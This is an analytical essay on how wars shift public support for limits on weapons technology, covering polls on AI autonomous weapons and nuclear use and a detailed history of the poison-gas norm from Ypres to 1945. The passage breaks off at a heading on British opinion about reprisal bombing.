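# How war changes public support for limits on military and security technology, and what that implies for limits on AI

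## What a restraint is, and how public support for it is measured

States limit what their armed forces and security services may do with technology. Treaties forbid poison gas and, among the countries that have joined them, landmines and cluster munitions. National laws set conditions on wiretapping and the bulk collection of phone records. For more than a decade, campaigners have sought a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person approving each attack. In a democracy, such limits rest partly on public support, and political scientists have tried for years to work out how much of the support people express in peacetime would last through a war.

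In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 48% of Americans opposed the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53% supported an American programme and 32% opposed it, as Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. This hypothetical reversed the balance without mentioning an attack, and a real war would give people much more to react to.

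### Restraints, norms and taboos

A *restraint* is a rule, law, treaty or policy that limits how anyone may build or use a military or security technology. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids gas in war, is a restraint, and so is a software company's condition that an army keep a human in charge of lethal force. An *AI restriction* is any restraint on AI, including such conditions, safety tests and limits on development. A *restraint norm* is a shared belief that nobody should use a technology in a certain way, whether or not a law forbids it.

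A *taboo* is a restraint norm so strong that people reject the act without weighing its benefits. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald did much to popularize the term in the study of weapons. Her *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition tied to danger. People expect awful or unpredictable consequences if anyone breaks it, and they believe that even a single use would cross a bright line and put everyone in a new world. On this account, the nuclear taboo is the belief about using the bomb, which is separate from the long record of nobody using it.

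If an aversion is a taboo by this definition, it should barely change when people's beliefs about advantages and drawbacks change. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) made this point when it reported the first attempt to run such a test on the American public. That work became *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Press, Sagan and Valentino, which found that willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically once they had an advantage over conventional weapons in destroying critical targets. Most of those who still refused seemed to fear setting a precedent that other states might later follow against the United States or its allies. The aversion therefore looks like a weak norm rather than a taboo.

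In a newer experiment, David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin varied the civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon in hypothetical strikes, and the type of weapon still affected Americans' judgments when deaths and effectiveness were equal, according to the Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*. So people consider more than consequences, even if large enough benefits can win them over. In *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* (2021), Tannenwald notes that political and military elites, like the public, may or may not hold a taboo.

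A *wartime shock* is an attack, the outbreak of a war, or a sharp rise in casualties or threat that makes people reconsider a restraint. Pearl Harbor and 11 September 2001 are obvious examples, but a bad month in a long war can also qualify.

### Opinion, law and conduct

Public opinion, law and military practice can diverge, as they have with nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since August 1945, but the law is much less settled. The World Court concluded in 1996 that nuclear use would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state fighting for its survival. The 2017 treaty that bans the weapons binds none of the states that have them. American opinion has shifted. In August 1945, 85% approved of the atomic bombings, while in 2015, 46% called them the right thing to do, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's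 use of nuclear weapons* (2017). When the Human Security Lab at UMass Amherst surveyed 1,500 Americans in the summer of 2024, 56% of the general public wanted far stricter conditions for a launch than current US policy imposes.

Leaders may hold back from using a weapon for reasons other than a taboo, so their conduct alone can make a taboo look stronger than it is. Tannenwald lists several such reasons, among them deterrence, fear of escalation and a lack of military use for the weapon, and therefore reserves the word "tradition" for the pattern of non-use.

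Opinion, law and conduct can also recover at different speeds. After a war, people may return to their old views while emergency powers stay in force. This pattern, in which powers or practices outlast the fear that led to them, is called a *ratchet*. It means that a recovery in the polls doesn't prove that the limit itself has returned. Conversely, a treaty sometimes remains in force through a war in which armies ignore it.

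### Three questions a pollster can ask

Pollsters can measure support for a restraint by asking whether breaking it is wrong in principle. In the same UMass Amherst survey, 83% said that a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. On AI, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults in March 2026 for the advocacy group ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and three quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment". Agreeing with this statement is easy because respondents don't have to give anything up.

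Pollsters can instead ask whether people would accept the act if it shortened the war. Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth wrote a fictional news story in which Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president must either march troops into Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the fighting. According to Stanford News, 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on experiments with variants of the same story, concludes that approval depends heavily on context and on the person answering.

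The remaining option is to ask whether people would accept the act if the enemy did it first. In March 2022, a month into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 72% of Americans would support nuclear retaliation if the United States suffered a nuclear attack, and 44% if a NATO ally did, as Sullivan reports in *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*. A few days later the Council asked about a Russian attack on an ally such as Poland or Germany. A third of respondents would never support American nuclear use, 27% would support it only to defend the United States itself, 23% only if Russia had used nuclear weapons first, and 15% without conditions.

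About half of the people in that second survey gave *conditional support* to the restraint, meaning support that depends on something else, such as whether the enemy observes it too. One such condition is *reciprocity*, which means keeping to a restraint as long as the other side does, and answering a breach in kind. Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms?*, found that Americans' views on treating prisoners of war depended on the enemy's behaviour, most of all among those who believed that the law committed the United States to humane treatment. These people seem to have thought that the law stopped binding one side if the other broke it, although the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners whatever the enemy does.

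The three questions get different answers because each raises different considerations. The in-principle question contains only the rule. The question about shortening the war weighs the rule against the lives of compatriots, and the question about the enemy's conduct brings in fairness and the hope of deterring a second attack. A person can call an act wrong, accept it as the lesser evil and demand it in retaliation without much inconsistency. People also object for different reasons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws on earlier work that separates moral conviction about machines killing people from opposition that depends on how well the weapons would perform. Only the second kind should weaken when a pollster tells respondents to assume that the weapons perform well.

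Scholars disagree about whether people's real view is the one they give unprompted or the one they give after hearing arguments. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons, without further prompting, and most were opposed. Michael Horowitz later asked a version of the question, then told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops and outperform the alternatives, and opposition fell. Horowitz concluded that public opposition depends on context. Carpenter objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had supplied only arguments in favour and had not mentioned malfunctions or civilian deaths. She also argued that such prompts show when people will depart from their moral starting point, not that they lack one.

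Carpenter is right that baseline answers are the better guide to whether a norm exists. Prompted answers are more useful for predicting wartime opinion, because people are also prompted by what they hear during a war. But they are a fair guide only if researchers prompt respondents both for and against a restraint, since people would hear both sides in a real public debate.

### Reading experiments and polls

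Researchers use a *survey experiment* to isolate the effect of one fact on opinion. They divide respondents at random into groups, give each group a slightly different version of a question, and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the wording. In one experiment described in Lawfare, for instance, the versions differed only in which country used nuclear weapons. People in the United States and India were no less willing to support a nuclear strike by an ally or partner than one by their own government.

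Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran scenario with 2,500 Americans, and OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* gives the figures. Respondents chose between a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and a ground war that would kill 20,000 American troops. When they had to lean one way, 57% leaned towards the strike. Asking about the ethics of attacking civilians first lowered that by 11 points, to 46%. About 80% of the people asked about ethics first agreed that targeting civilians is "always wrong", so at least a quarter of this group must have agreed with the principle and still leaned towards the strike.

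In the same study, 72% of those who did not know that such a strike is illegal preferred it, against 45% of those who did know. This gap is bigger but is weaker evidence, because legal knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who know the Geneva Conventions may differ from the rest in many other ways. When another group wrote down what they would do as president, only 34% chose the strike, and nearly half rejected both options in favour of negotiating, withdrawing or bombing only military targets.

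The forced choice therefore exaggerates support for the strike. But a hypothetical scenario may understate it, because no thought experiment can re-create the urgency and emotion of 1945, as Sagan and Valentino say of their own design. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

Survey questions can change the beliefs they are meant to measure. In *Breaking Bad?*, by Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, people who had just considered the Iran bombing scenario were much more likely to say that bombing civilians is legal than people who answered the legal question first, UMass Amherst reported. Missing information can also distort results. Chu argues that earlier studies failed to detect reciprocity because their comparison groups were told nothing about the enemy and made assumptions that the researchers could not see.

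Ordinary polls have the same problems, but they are harder to notice. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, noticed that pollsters who asked about American drone strikes described the targets as "suspected terrorists" or "high-level terrorism suspects", which assumes the government's account of them is correct. In Kreps's experiment, described in Good Authority, support for the strikes was about 52% under a standard wording and 27% to 29% when the question raised doubts about who the targets were and what happened to civilians nearby.

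Changes in support are measured in *percentage points*, the difference between two percentages. The rise from 39% to 53% in Gallup's polling is 14 points, though it means 36 percent more supporters. Every figure also has a margin of error. At the usual 95% level of confidence, it is roughly 98/√*n* points for a random sample of *n* people and an evenly divided public, or about 2 points for ARI's 2,200 respondents. Gallup (2026) reports 4 points for a June 2026 sample of 1,001, more than the formula's 3, because pollsters usually add an allowance for weighting the sample to match the population. The difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly 6 points, so smaller changes may be noise.

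A change in question wording can distort a comparison between polls more than sampling error does. Gallup's 39% in 2025 was support for *developing* AI-enabled weapons. In February 2026 figures collected by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 21% of Americans favoured *deploying* AI-controlled weapons, and another 49% supported research without deployment. Comparing Gallup's 39% with either the 21% or the combined 70% would show a change in support that didn't happen. Headlines can change the wording again. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) names China, while Gallup's own write-up refers only to other nations.

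Measuring a trend requires asking comparable samples the same question in the same way. University of Maryland surveys did this for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. After receiving a briefing and the arguments on both sides, 81% of Americans favoured a treaty in 2024 and 74% in 2025. That seven-point drop is just large enough to take seriously. Approval of the Hiroshima bombing fell from 85% to 46%, but the first poll asked whether people approved of it and the second whether it was the right thing to do. Still, the 39-point drop is far larger than the change in wording is likely to explain.

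### How a war could move opinion

War could change people's answers in several ways. People who fear an attack may start to see a forbidden weapon as protection. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 and expected those who saw more risk in AI to be less supportive of its military use. Those respondents were instead more supportive, possibly because they thought their side could not risk going without it. Real casualties may also move people more than the soldiers in the Iran story, who were only a number, and may add a wish for revenge. Enemy conduct matters to everyone whose support for a limit is conditional, because the enemy may break the condition. Political leaders and parties also send signals, called *elite cues*, that people use to form their own opinions. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) thought fictional scenarios were too far removed from real politics,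 so they studied these cues through Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election.

The *rally effect* is a short-lived rise in support for a government at the start of an international crisis. It affects support for a restraint indirectly, when people who have come to trust a president more also accept what the president asks for, often while opposition politicians keep quiet. Because the effect usually fades within months, the same poll question can get very different answers in the second week of a war and in its second year.

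## Poison gas, 1915 to 1945

Armies broke the first international ban on poison gas in 1915, but most kept to its successor in the Second World War. Gas killed more than 90,000 people and injured about a million in the First World War, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022). A generation later, Germany murdered Jews with gas in its extermination camps and Japan gassed Chinese troops, but the Germans and the Western Allies never used gas against each other's armies. Opinion polling began only between the wars, so evidence of what the public thought is thin for the First World War and better for the Second.

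### Ypres and the British reply

At the Hague conference of 1899, before anyone had built a gas shell, governments promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it would matter little, according to Tannenwald and the political scientist Richard Price in *Norms and Deterrence*. It applied only to wars between countries that had joined it, and it lapsed if an outsider entered the war. The United States did not join, mainly because it doubted that an agreement would restrain a country at war.

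On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over unprotected French colonial and Canadian soldiers. Stanley Fair, an officer in the US Army's Chemical Corps, counts 15,000 casualties, including 5,000 dead, in *What's Wrong With Gas Warfare?* (1966). The attack opened an 8,000-yard gap in the Allied line. Germany had kept to the letter of the Hague declaration, which banned gas projectiles but not cylinders. It called the attack retaliation for French tear-gas grenades and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery.

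British readers learned of the attack slowly. France kept reporters away from its army, and Britain's official "Eye Witness", Major Ernest Swinton, reported it five days late and in vague terms to prevent panic. Two days later the public could read a report by John Haldane, an expert on breathing, who had examined Canadian soldiers as they struggled for air. The newspapers were furious. The Daily Express compared the Germans to savages who had learned chemistry, and The Times predicted that the gas would deepen "our indignation and our resolution".

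That resolution soon led Britain to use gas itself. On 18 May Lord Kitchener, the Secretary of State for War, told the House of Lords that British troops would have to use similar methods, because they would otherwise fight at an unjustifiable disadvantage. On 25 September, five months after Ypres, the British released chlorine at Loos in northern France, and in places the wind blew it back over their own men. Some commanders disliked using gas. Charles Fergusson, who led an army corps, called it cowardly, but thought that Britain should copy the enemy if it could not win otherwise. Gas was routine by the time American soldiers encountered it in February 1918, and Fair describes their reaction as anger rather than horror.

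This is weak evidence about the British public. Nobody polled people on whether they approved of retaliation. Newspapers printed what the censors allowed, ministers' speeches show only what the government thought it could defend, and most of the surviving private comments on gas come from soldiers. Winston Churchill claimed in 1944 that everybody had used gas in the previous war "without a word of complaint from the moralists or the Church". He was arguing for using gas, and he exaggerated, since the International Committee of the Red Cross had publicly appealed against it in February 1918. Still, the British decision to retaliate caused far less uproar than Ypres had.

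The outrage was more consistent with retaliation than it first appears, because the press condemned Germany for breaking an agreement, and that breach gave Britain a reason to answer in kind. Price notes in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) that people who called gas cruel in 1915 rarely compared its effects with those of high explosive. Anyone who had made that comparison and still thought gas was worse would have had a reason to oppose using it even in retaliation, which people who mainly objected to German treachery lacked.

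### How the ban came back

By the armistice, gas was a standard weapon and had caused 27.3% of the casualties in the American force in Europe. Yet by 1925, governments had agreed to a broader ban than the one they had broken during the war.

Price and Tannenwald trace this revival partly to a lobbying campaign that backfired. In the United States and Britain, chemical companies wanted protective tariffs and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive peacetime budgets, so both spread wildly exaggerated stories about the gas weapons of the future. Opponents repeated the stories to argue against gas, and nobody contradicted either side until it was too late. The public came to fear gas far more than the danger justified, even though soldiers could protect themselves against it better than against other new offensive weapons. Artists and writers added to the fear. John Singer Sargent's painting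 *Gassed*, exhibited in 1919, depicts blindfolded soldiers on their way to a clearing station, and Will Irwin's book *The Next War* (1921) described a future gas war to argue for disarmament.

Diplomats discussed gas at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. A subcommittee of experts advised treating it like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use anyway. Other delegates went along because they thought they were only restating old promises, and because the ban left them free to prepare for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its submarine rules, but negotiators reused its gas clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Price and Tannenwald think the negotiators would probably not have agreed on anything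 without the forgotten Hague declaration to point back to.

Most countries that joined the Geneva Protocol attached a reservation that it would stop binding them toward any power that violated it. Price points out that the promise not to use gas first comes from these reservations, not from the Protocol itself. A citizen who supported the ban only as long as the enemy kept to it therefore held the same position as most of the governments that had joined.

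The US Senate rejected the Geneva Protocol. Senator James Wadsworth called gas the least cruel weapon in modern war, citing a report by the Army's Surgeon General which showed that few gas casualties died. The American Legion, the Veterans of Foreign Wars and the Association of Military Surgeons sent telegrams opposing the Protocol. Senator David Reed complained that the ban would force American troops to shoot or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought, instead of using gas to blind its fighters for an hour or so. Thomas Heflin, who led the Protocol's supporters, mocked witnesses who explained "how delightful gas is". The United States ratified the Protocol only in 1975.

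The debate shows that the norm was still far from a taboo. Senators openly defended gas on humanitarian grounds, as did veterans' organisations whose members had served in a gas war. When Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, its government denied doing so until the last year of the war and never argued that gas was humane. Price and Tannenwald take this change in what people were willing to argue as a sign that the norm had strengthened.

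Italy had ratified the Protocol but broke it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, when its aircraft sprayed gas over soldiers and civilians. Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations in June 1936 that a "fine death-dealing rain" had fallen on women, cattle, rivers and pastures. Italy called this a reprisal for Ethiopian crimes and said that Ethiopia did not deserve to rank as a civilised nation. Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used gas against unprotected Chinese troops between 1937 and 1943. The largest reported attack was at Ichang in October 1941.

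It is uncertain how Americans reacted to the gas attacks in Ethiopia, and Fair quotes two later assessments that contradict each other. According to one, newspaper photographs of gassed men, women and children greatly strengthened the belief that chemical weapons were inadmissible. The historian Thomas Bailey remembered people becoming less and less distressed and gradually accepting such attacks as part of "civilized warfare". Both could be true of different people, and no poll settles the question. Who the victims were may also have affected reactions. The Hague declaration had protected only the countries that joined it, and some Europeans thought looser rules applied in colonial wars, so they did not see the breach in Ethiopia as much of a guide to a war in Europe.

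### What Americans said about gassing Japan

The United States entered the Second World War with no treaty obligation to refrain from using gas. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan went on using gas against China, but in June 1943 he publicly promised that the United States would "under no circumstances" use it first. He said that the general opinion of civilised mankind had outlawed gas.

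The first serious pressure on this promise came in November 1943, when American forces suffered more than 3,400 casualties in the four-day battle for the Pacific atoll of Tarawa. The Washington Times-Herald declared in an editorial, "We Should Have Used Gas at Tarawa". TIME's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* said sensitive Americans shuddered at the editorial, and added that the public was right to oppose gas but for the wrong reasons, because lurid writing had shaped its ideas. About three quarters of Americans then opposed starting gas warfare, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985), by the historian Barton Bernstein.

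Gallup asked about using gas several times as the fighting moved closer to Japan. In the National WWII Museum's version of the results, 75% disapproved in September 1944, 65% in March 1945 after the battle of Iwo Jima, and 54% in June as the battle of Okinawa ended. In March, Gallup asked whether people would approve of using gas against the Japanese "if it would shorten the war in the Pacific". The 21-point fall in nine months looks like the result of casualties weakening the norm against gas.

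Fair took his figures from a standard collection of wartime polls, and they make the trend less clear.

| Poll | What Gallup asked about, according to Fair | Opposed, according to Fair | Opposed, according to the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Gassing enemy cities to shorten the war | 71% (Japanese cities), 76% (German cities) | 75% |
| March 1945 | Gassing Japanese soldiers | 63% | 65% |
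| May 1945 | Gassing Japanese soldiers | 65% | no figure |
| June 1945 | Gassing the Japanese to save American lives | 49% | 54% |

According to Fair, the target in the poll question changed from cities to soldiers between the first and second polls, and the reason given for using gas changed before the last. Pollsters asked the same thing only in March and May, and opposition barely moved between those polls, although the Okinawa campaign began on 1 April and Roosevelt died on 12 April. Opposition fell in June, when the question mentioned American lives. The new wording could account for much of the fall, since Americans responded to the same consideration seven decades later when asked about the hypothetical invasion of Iran. The worsening battle could also account for some of it, and the polls cannot show how much each contributed.

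The two versions also disagree on the size of the June result. Fair reports 40% in favour and 49% against, and *Fallout* (2023), a chapter in a book on American vengeance and virtue, gives nearly the same numbers. Leaving out the 11% who gave neither answer raises 49% to 55%, which may explain most of the museum's higher figure. In either version, opponents of gas still outnumbered supporters after three and a half years of war and at the end of one of the bloodiest battles in the Pacific, even though the question mentioned the lives at stake. *Fallout* contrasts this with the overwhelming approval of the atomic bombings two months later, and attributes the difference to most Americans having no idea what an atomic bomb did.

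Much of the opposition was conditional. In March and May, Gallup also asked opponents for their reasons, and the largest group said they would favour gas only if the Japanese used it first. Japan had already used it against China, so these people either did not know that or were thinking of an attack on Americans. Roosevelt had promised to treat a gas attack on China as an attack on the United States, which gave him an excuse to retaliate. He held back because he concluded, correctly, from the scattered reports that local commanders were responsible.

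### The view from the barracks

Soldiers have more to gain than civilians from a weapon that might shorten a war. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, a 2024 study in the Journal of Politics, uses a declassified survey of a representative sample of enlisted US soldiers in Hawaii in 1944. In the survey, 24% favoured using gas first and 67% favoured using it only in retaliation. In total, 91% supported using gas in some circumstances, but almost three quarters of that group would have waited for Japan to use it first.

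The 24% is close to the largest share of civilians who could have favoured first use at the time, since about 75% opposed it. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that men waiting to fight Japan were much keener on first use than people at home. The troops also took the threat of gas seriously. *What the Soldier Thinks*, the War Department's wartime digest, reported that almost nine in ten air service troops in one Pacific zone called training in gas defence important or absolutely necessary. Both results may come from a survey on chemical warfare training, listed by the National Archives, that reached 648 air service men in the Central Pacific in October 1944. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points.

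The study found that soldiers whose instructors had exposed them to tear gas in basic training were less willing to use chemical weapons than soldiers who had not been exposed. It concludes that direct physical experience can build support for a taboo even in a war that otherwise encourages people to drop it. This is hard to reconcile with the veterans' organisations' lobbying against the Geneva Protocol, although their telegrams may not have reflected what their members felt, and the Army's doctors could tell them that most gas casualties recovered. If the finding holds generally, people who have only read about a weapon may give up their objections to it more easily than people who have felt some of its effects.

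### Marshall's proposal

General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, came closest to overturning Roosevelt's promise. After Iwo Jima, he proposed using gas on Okinawa before the landing. He planned to push the island's inhabitants to a remote area and keep the Japanese garrison in gas masks for about a week, so that American troops could take the island with few losses. He later blamed the British for stopping the plan because they feared that Germany would use gas in Europe in the last weeks of the war.

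Germany's surrender on 8 May removed that fear. On 29 May Marshall again raised the use of gas with Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Marshall said the Army need not use its newest or strongest agent. It could "just drench them and sicken them" in the last pockets of resistance, perhaps with mustard gas. He argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers and that the Army could keep it away from civilians. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the south-west Pacific, went further and saw no reason not to use "any kind of gas" on Japan itself.

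Marshall's staff addressed public opinion directly in a June paper. They knew that support for gas had grown to nearly 40% since Iwo Jima, and they thought a "program of education" could overcome the remaining prejudice by comparing gas with weapons already in use and stressing the lives it would save. In another report, the Army considered whether the government could hide a decision to use gas behind a staged Japanese attack, and judged that the secret would probably not last. Both documents suggest that officials thought public opinion mattered.

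The proposal stalled. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Roosevelt and then to Harry Truman, reminded Marshall on 20 June that Roosevelt had ruled out first use. Leahy had told Roosevelt in 1944 that gas and germ warfare would violate every Christian ethic he had ever heard of. Bernstein found no record of a reply from the heads of the Navy or the Army Air Forces and concluded that Marshall apparently never took the plan to Truman.

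Marshall's readiness is hard to explain if the norm against gas is a taboo, because a taboo is supposed to keep people from weighing the act at all. In 2013 the political scientist Thomas Dolan offered an explanation based on psychological studies of trade-offs. People treat some values as protected, meaning they refuse to trade them for ordinary gains such as money or convenience and find it shameful even to consider doing so. This refusal gives a taboo its power over an individual. But when two protected values conflict, a person has to betray one of them, and refusing to think about the choice no longer spares them guilt. A commander's duty to his soldiers is a protected value. Once Marshall saw gas as a way to honour that duty, the choice became tragic instead of unthinkable, and he could start to compare the options. On this account, whether a state then breaks the taboo depends on how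 many other decision makers, and how much of society, feel the same conflict.

Parts of the record fit Dolan's reading well. At the same meeting, Marshall urged that the first atomic bomb be dropped on a purely military target, such as a large naval installation, and that civilians be warned before any attack on a manufacturing area. He plainly cared about some limits on killing. The limits he placed on gas, with a milder agent and only soldiers as targets, look like an attempt to reduce a wrong. Other parts fit less well. Bernstein notes that when Marshall later recalled the plans, he never mentioned that gas was inhumane. The claim that gas was no worse than a flamethrower also implies there was no principle to betray. People often use such arguments to talk themselves out of a moral conflict after they have decided, so the claim doesn't refute Dolan. But it leaves open whether Marshall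 felt the choice was tragic or simply didn't share the taboo.

The June poll gives some support to Dolan's condition about society. Its question raised the same conflict by mentioning American lives, and two in five respondents accepted the use of gas on those terms. That was enough support to encourage Marshall's staff, but too little for a president to reverse policy safely.

### Why nobody used gas

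Historians have usually attributed the absence of gas from the main battlefields to fear of retaliation, armies' unreadiness to use it, and moral and legal revulsion, which Roosevelt's promise expressed most strongly.

Fear of retaliation is a good explanation for why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other on European battlefields in the Second World War. When William Porter, the head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, pleaded to use gas after the battle of Tarawa, his superiors answered that this might give Germany an excuse to use it against the coming landings in France. Churchill wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas after Germany's V-1 flying bombs struck Britain in June 1944, but British military advisers warned that Germany would probably reply in kind and that bombers had better uses. Hitler, who had been injured by gas in 1918, probably feared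 Allied reprisals too.

Fear of retaliation is a much weaker explanation for American restraint in the Pacific. The United States produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents during the war and Japan 7,500. Without control of the air, Japan could not have used gas on American forces outside its home islands, and after May 1945 Germany could no longer retaliate. Army planners expected only limited Japanese reprisals against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Price and Tannenwald add a more basic objection. Governments in this war bombed each other's cities knowing the enemy would do the same, so anyone who cites fear of retaliation still has to explain why leaders feared gas more than incendiary bombs.

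Unreadiness also only partly explains why gas was not used. The Chemical Warfare Service had about 500 Army personnel in the mid-1930s, but by 1942 it had more than 60,000 employees and a budget of a billion dollars. The foreword to the U.S. Army's official history, *Chemicals in Combat*, describes a service that was ready for a kind of war that did not happen. Unreadiness mattered more in the early years and in other countries, but that unreadiness itself needs explaining. According to Price, the legal ban was at least part of the reason Germany gave gas a low priority, while Jeffrey Legro, who compared three wartime restraints, stressed the cultures of military organisations. American admirals and air commanders also doubted that gas was worth using. Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, thought it less effective than high explosive "hit for hit and pound for pound".

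Roosevelt's opposition was important because it discouraged planners who knew his views from developing serious proposals, so few reached him. After he died, his promise still stood, and Truman would have had to break it in public. Fair thinks the 1943 statement also shaped the polls, which would make it an unusually strong elite cue. That is plausible but hard to test without a poll from before the statement. The only available hint is that opposition in the polls held steady between March and May 1945, a period that included Roosevelt's death.

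Price traces the special ban on gas to a declaration that delegates thought unimportant, a lobbying campaign that misfired, and a series of treaties that each cited the one before. He argues that nothing about the weapon itself made the ban inevitable. Churchill gave a version of this argument in 1944, when he complained that the rules were "simply a question of fashion changing", since the bombing of open cities had been forbidden in one war and normal in the next. Churchill meant this as a reason to ignore the rule against gas. Price, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2013, accepts that death by gas may be no worse than death by other weapons but still thinks the taboo worth upholding.

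The rule against gas had real effects, even if its origins were accidental. American commanders could use flamethrowers and phosphorus as ordinary weapons, but using gas required a decision at the highest level, and Truman would have had to explain it to Congress, the Allies and the voters. Gas offered a modest military advantage that was not worth this trouble, which is probably the best explanation for why the United States did not use it in the Pacific in 1945. Roosevelt's promise held, but it was never tested by an invasion of Japan. Bernstein thinks that if the war had dragged on into the winter, with thousands more American deaths, the public might have demanded gas and Truman might have given in.

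After the war, the record of non-use strengthened the norm against gas. One argument in a later Senate hearing on Iraq was that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, although nobody in the room knew why he had not. No poll series shows when Americans returned to their earlier views, but they clearly had by March 1965, when news that South Vietnamese forces were using American-supplied tear gas caused outrage at home and abroad. Fair, who wanted the public to accept gas as a legitimate weapon, wrote his study out of frustration at that reaction.

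### Opposition in public and in private

Americans still dislike chemical weapons more than their effects alone would justify. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports how 1,046 Americans judged hypothetical strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. Other things being equal, they preferred strikes with conventional weapons or cluster munitions to chemical strikes, and slightly preferred chemical strikes to biological or nuclear ones. An earlier study by Smetana and colleagues found that respondents considered chemical weapons even less acceptable than nuclear ones, perhaps because people associate chemical weapons with rogue states.

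Some of this opposition may be insincere, because people who think a weapon is acceptable may expect others to condemn them for saying so. Political scientists call such people insincere norm-holders, and an ordinary poll cannot tell them apart from sincere ones. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, looked for them with *list experiments*. In a list experiment, researchers show one randomly chosen group several harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents have no reason to lie because they don't reveal their view on any single statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.25, then about 25% of people agree with the sensitive one.

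In three list experiments, an estimated 10% to 17% of Americans misstated their views on chemical weapons when asked directly. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's summary of the work puts open support for using chemical weapons in war at about 10% of the public and hidden support at about 15%, for a total of about a quarter. These estimates are imprecise because the harmless items on the lists add noise to every answer, and the experiments asked about war in general during peacetime. Even so, a direct question seems to miss more than half of the support for chemical weapons.

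Hidden support for a weapon could make the norm against it collapse faster than polls suggest. If a war makes it respectable to favour gas, people who always favoured it can say so. Some of the Americans who approved of gas in June 1945 may have favoured it all along, though nobody ran list experiments then to check. Blair and colleagues warn that a shock like the 11 September attacks could shrink today's majority against gas, much as those attacks weakened the norm against torture. They also think that insincere support for the norm is better than none. Germany defended gas in 1915 as more humane than other weapons, whereas Bashar al-Assad, whose forces gassed Syrians a century later, called its use "a crime" and denied that they had used it.

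## City bombing and the atomic bomb

Britain and Germany burned each other's cities in the Second World War, though neither dropped gas on the other. The view that aircraft should spare civilians was widely held in the late 1930s, but it lost support in Britain during the first winter of heavy bombing. Opinion on the atomic bomb moved the other way. Americans overwhelmingly approved when their government used it in August 1945, but by October most thought nobody should use it again.

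### Condemnation before the war

German and Italian aircraft destroyed much of the Basque town of Guernica in April 1937, and Japanese aircraft began bombing Chinese cities that summer. Governments outside these wars condemned both campaigns. In 1938 the British Prime Minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that deliberate attacks on civilians broke international law, and the Assembly of the League of Nations adopted a resolution saying the same. The US State Department urged American manufacturers not to sell aircraft to countries that bombed civilians. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the European powers to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. He said such bombing had "sickened the hearts of every civilized man and woman". Britain, France and Germany agreed.

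No treaty required governments to keep the promise. Lawyers had drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but governments never adopted them. Roosevelt also asked each government to keep the promise only as long as its opponents did, a condition similar to the reservations that most countries had attached to the Geneva Protocol. The condemnations came from leaders whose own cities were safe, so they are poor evidence of which limits voters would still support under attack.

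Germany bombed Warsaw that same month and Rotterdam on 14 May 1940. The next day, Britain allowed its bombers to attack industrial targets in the Ruhr. In late August, German bombs fell on central London and British aircraft raided Berlin. On 7 September, Germany began the Blitz, eight months of heavy raids on British cities.

### British opinion on reprisals

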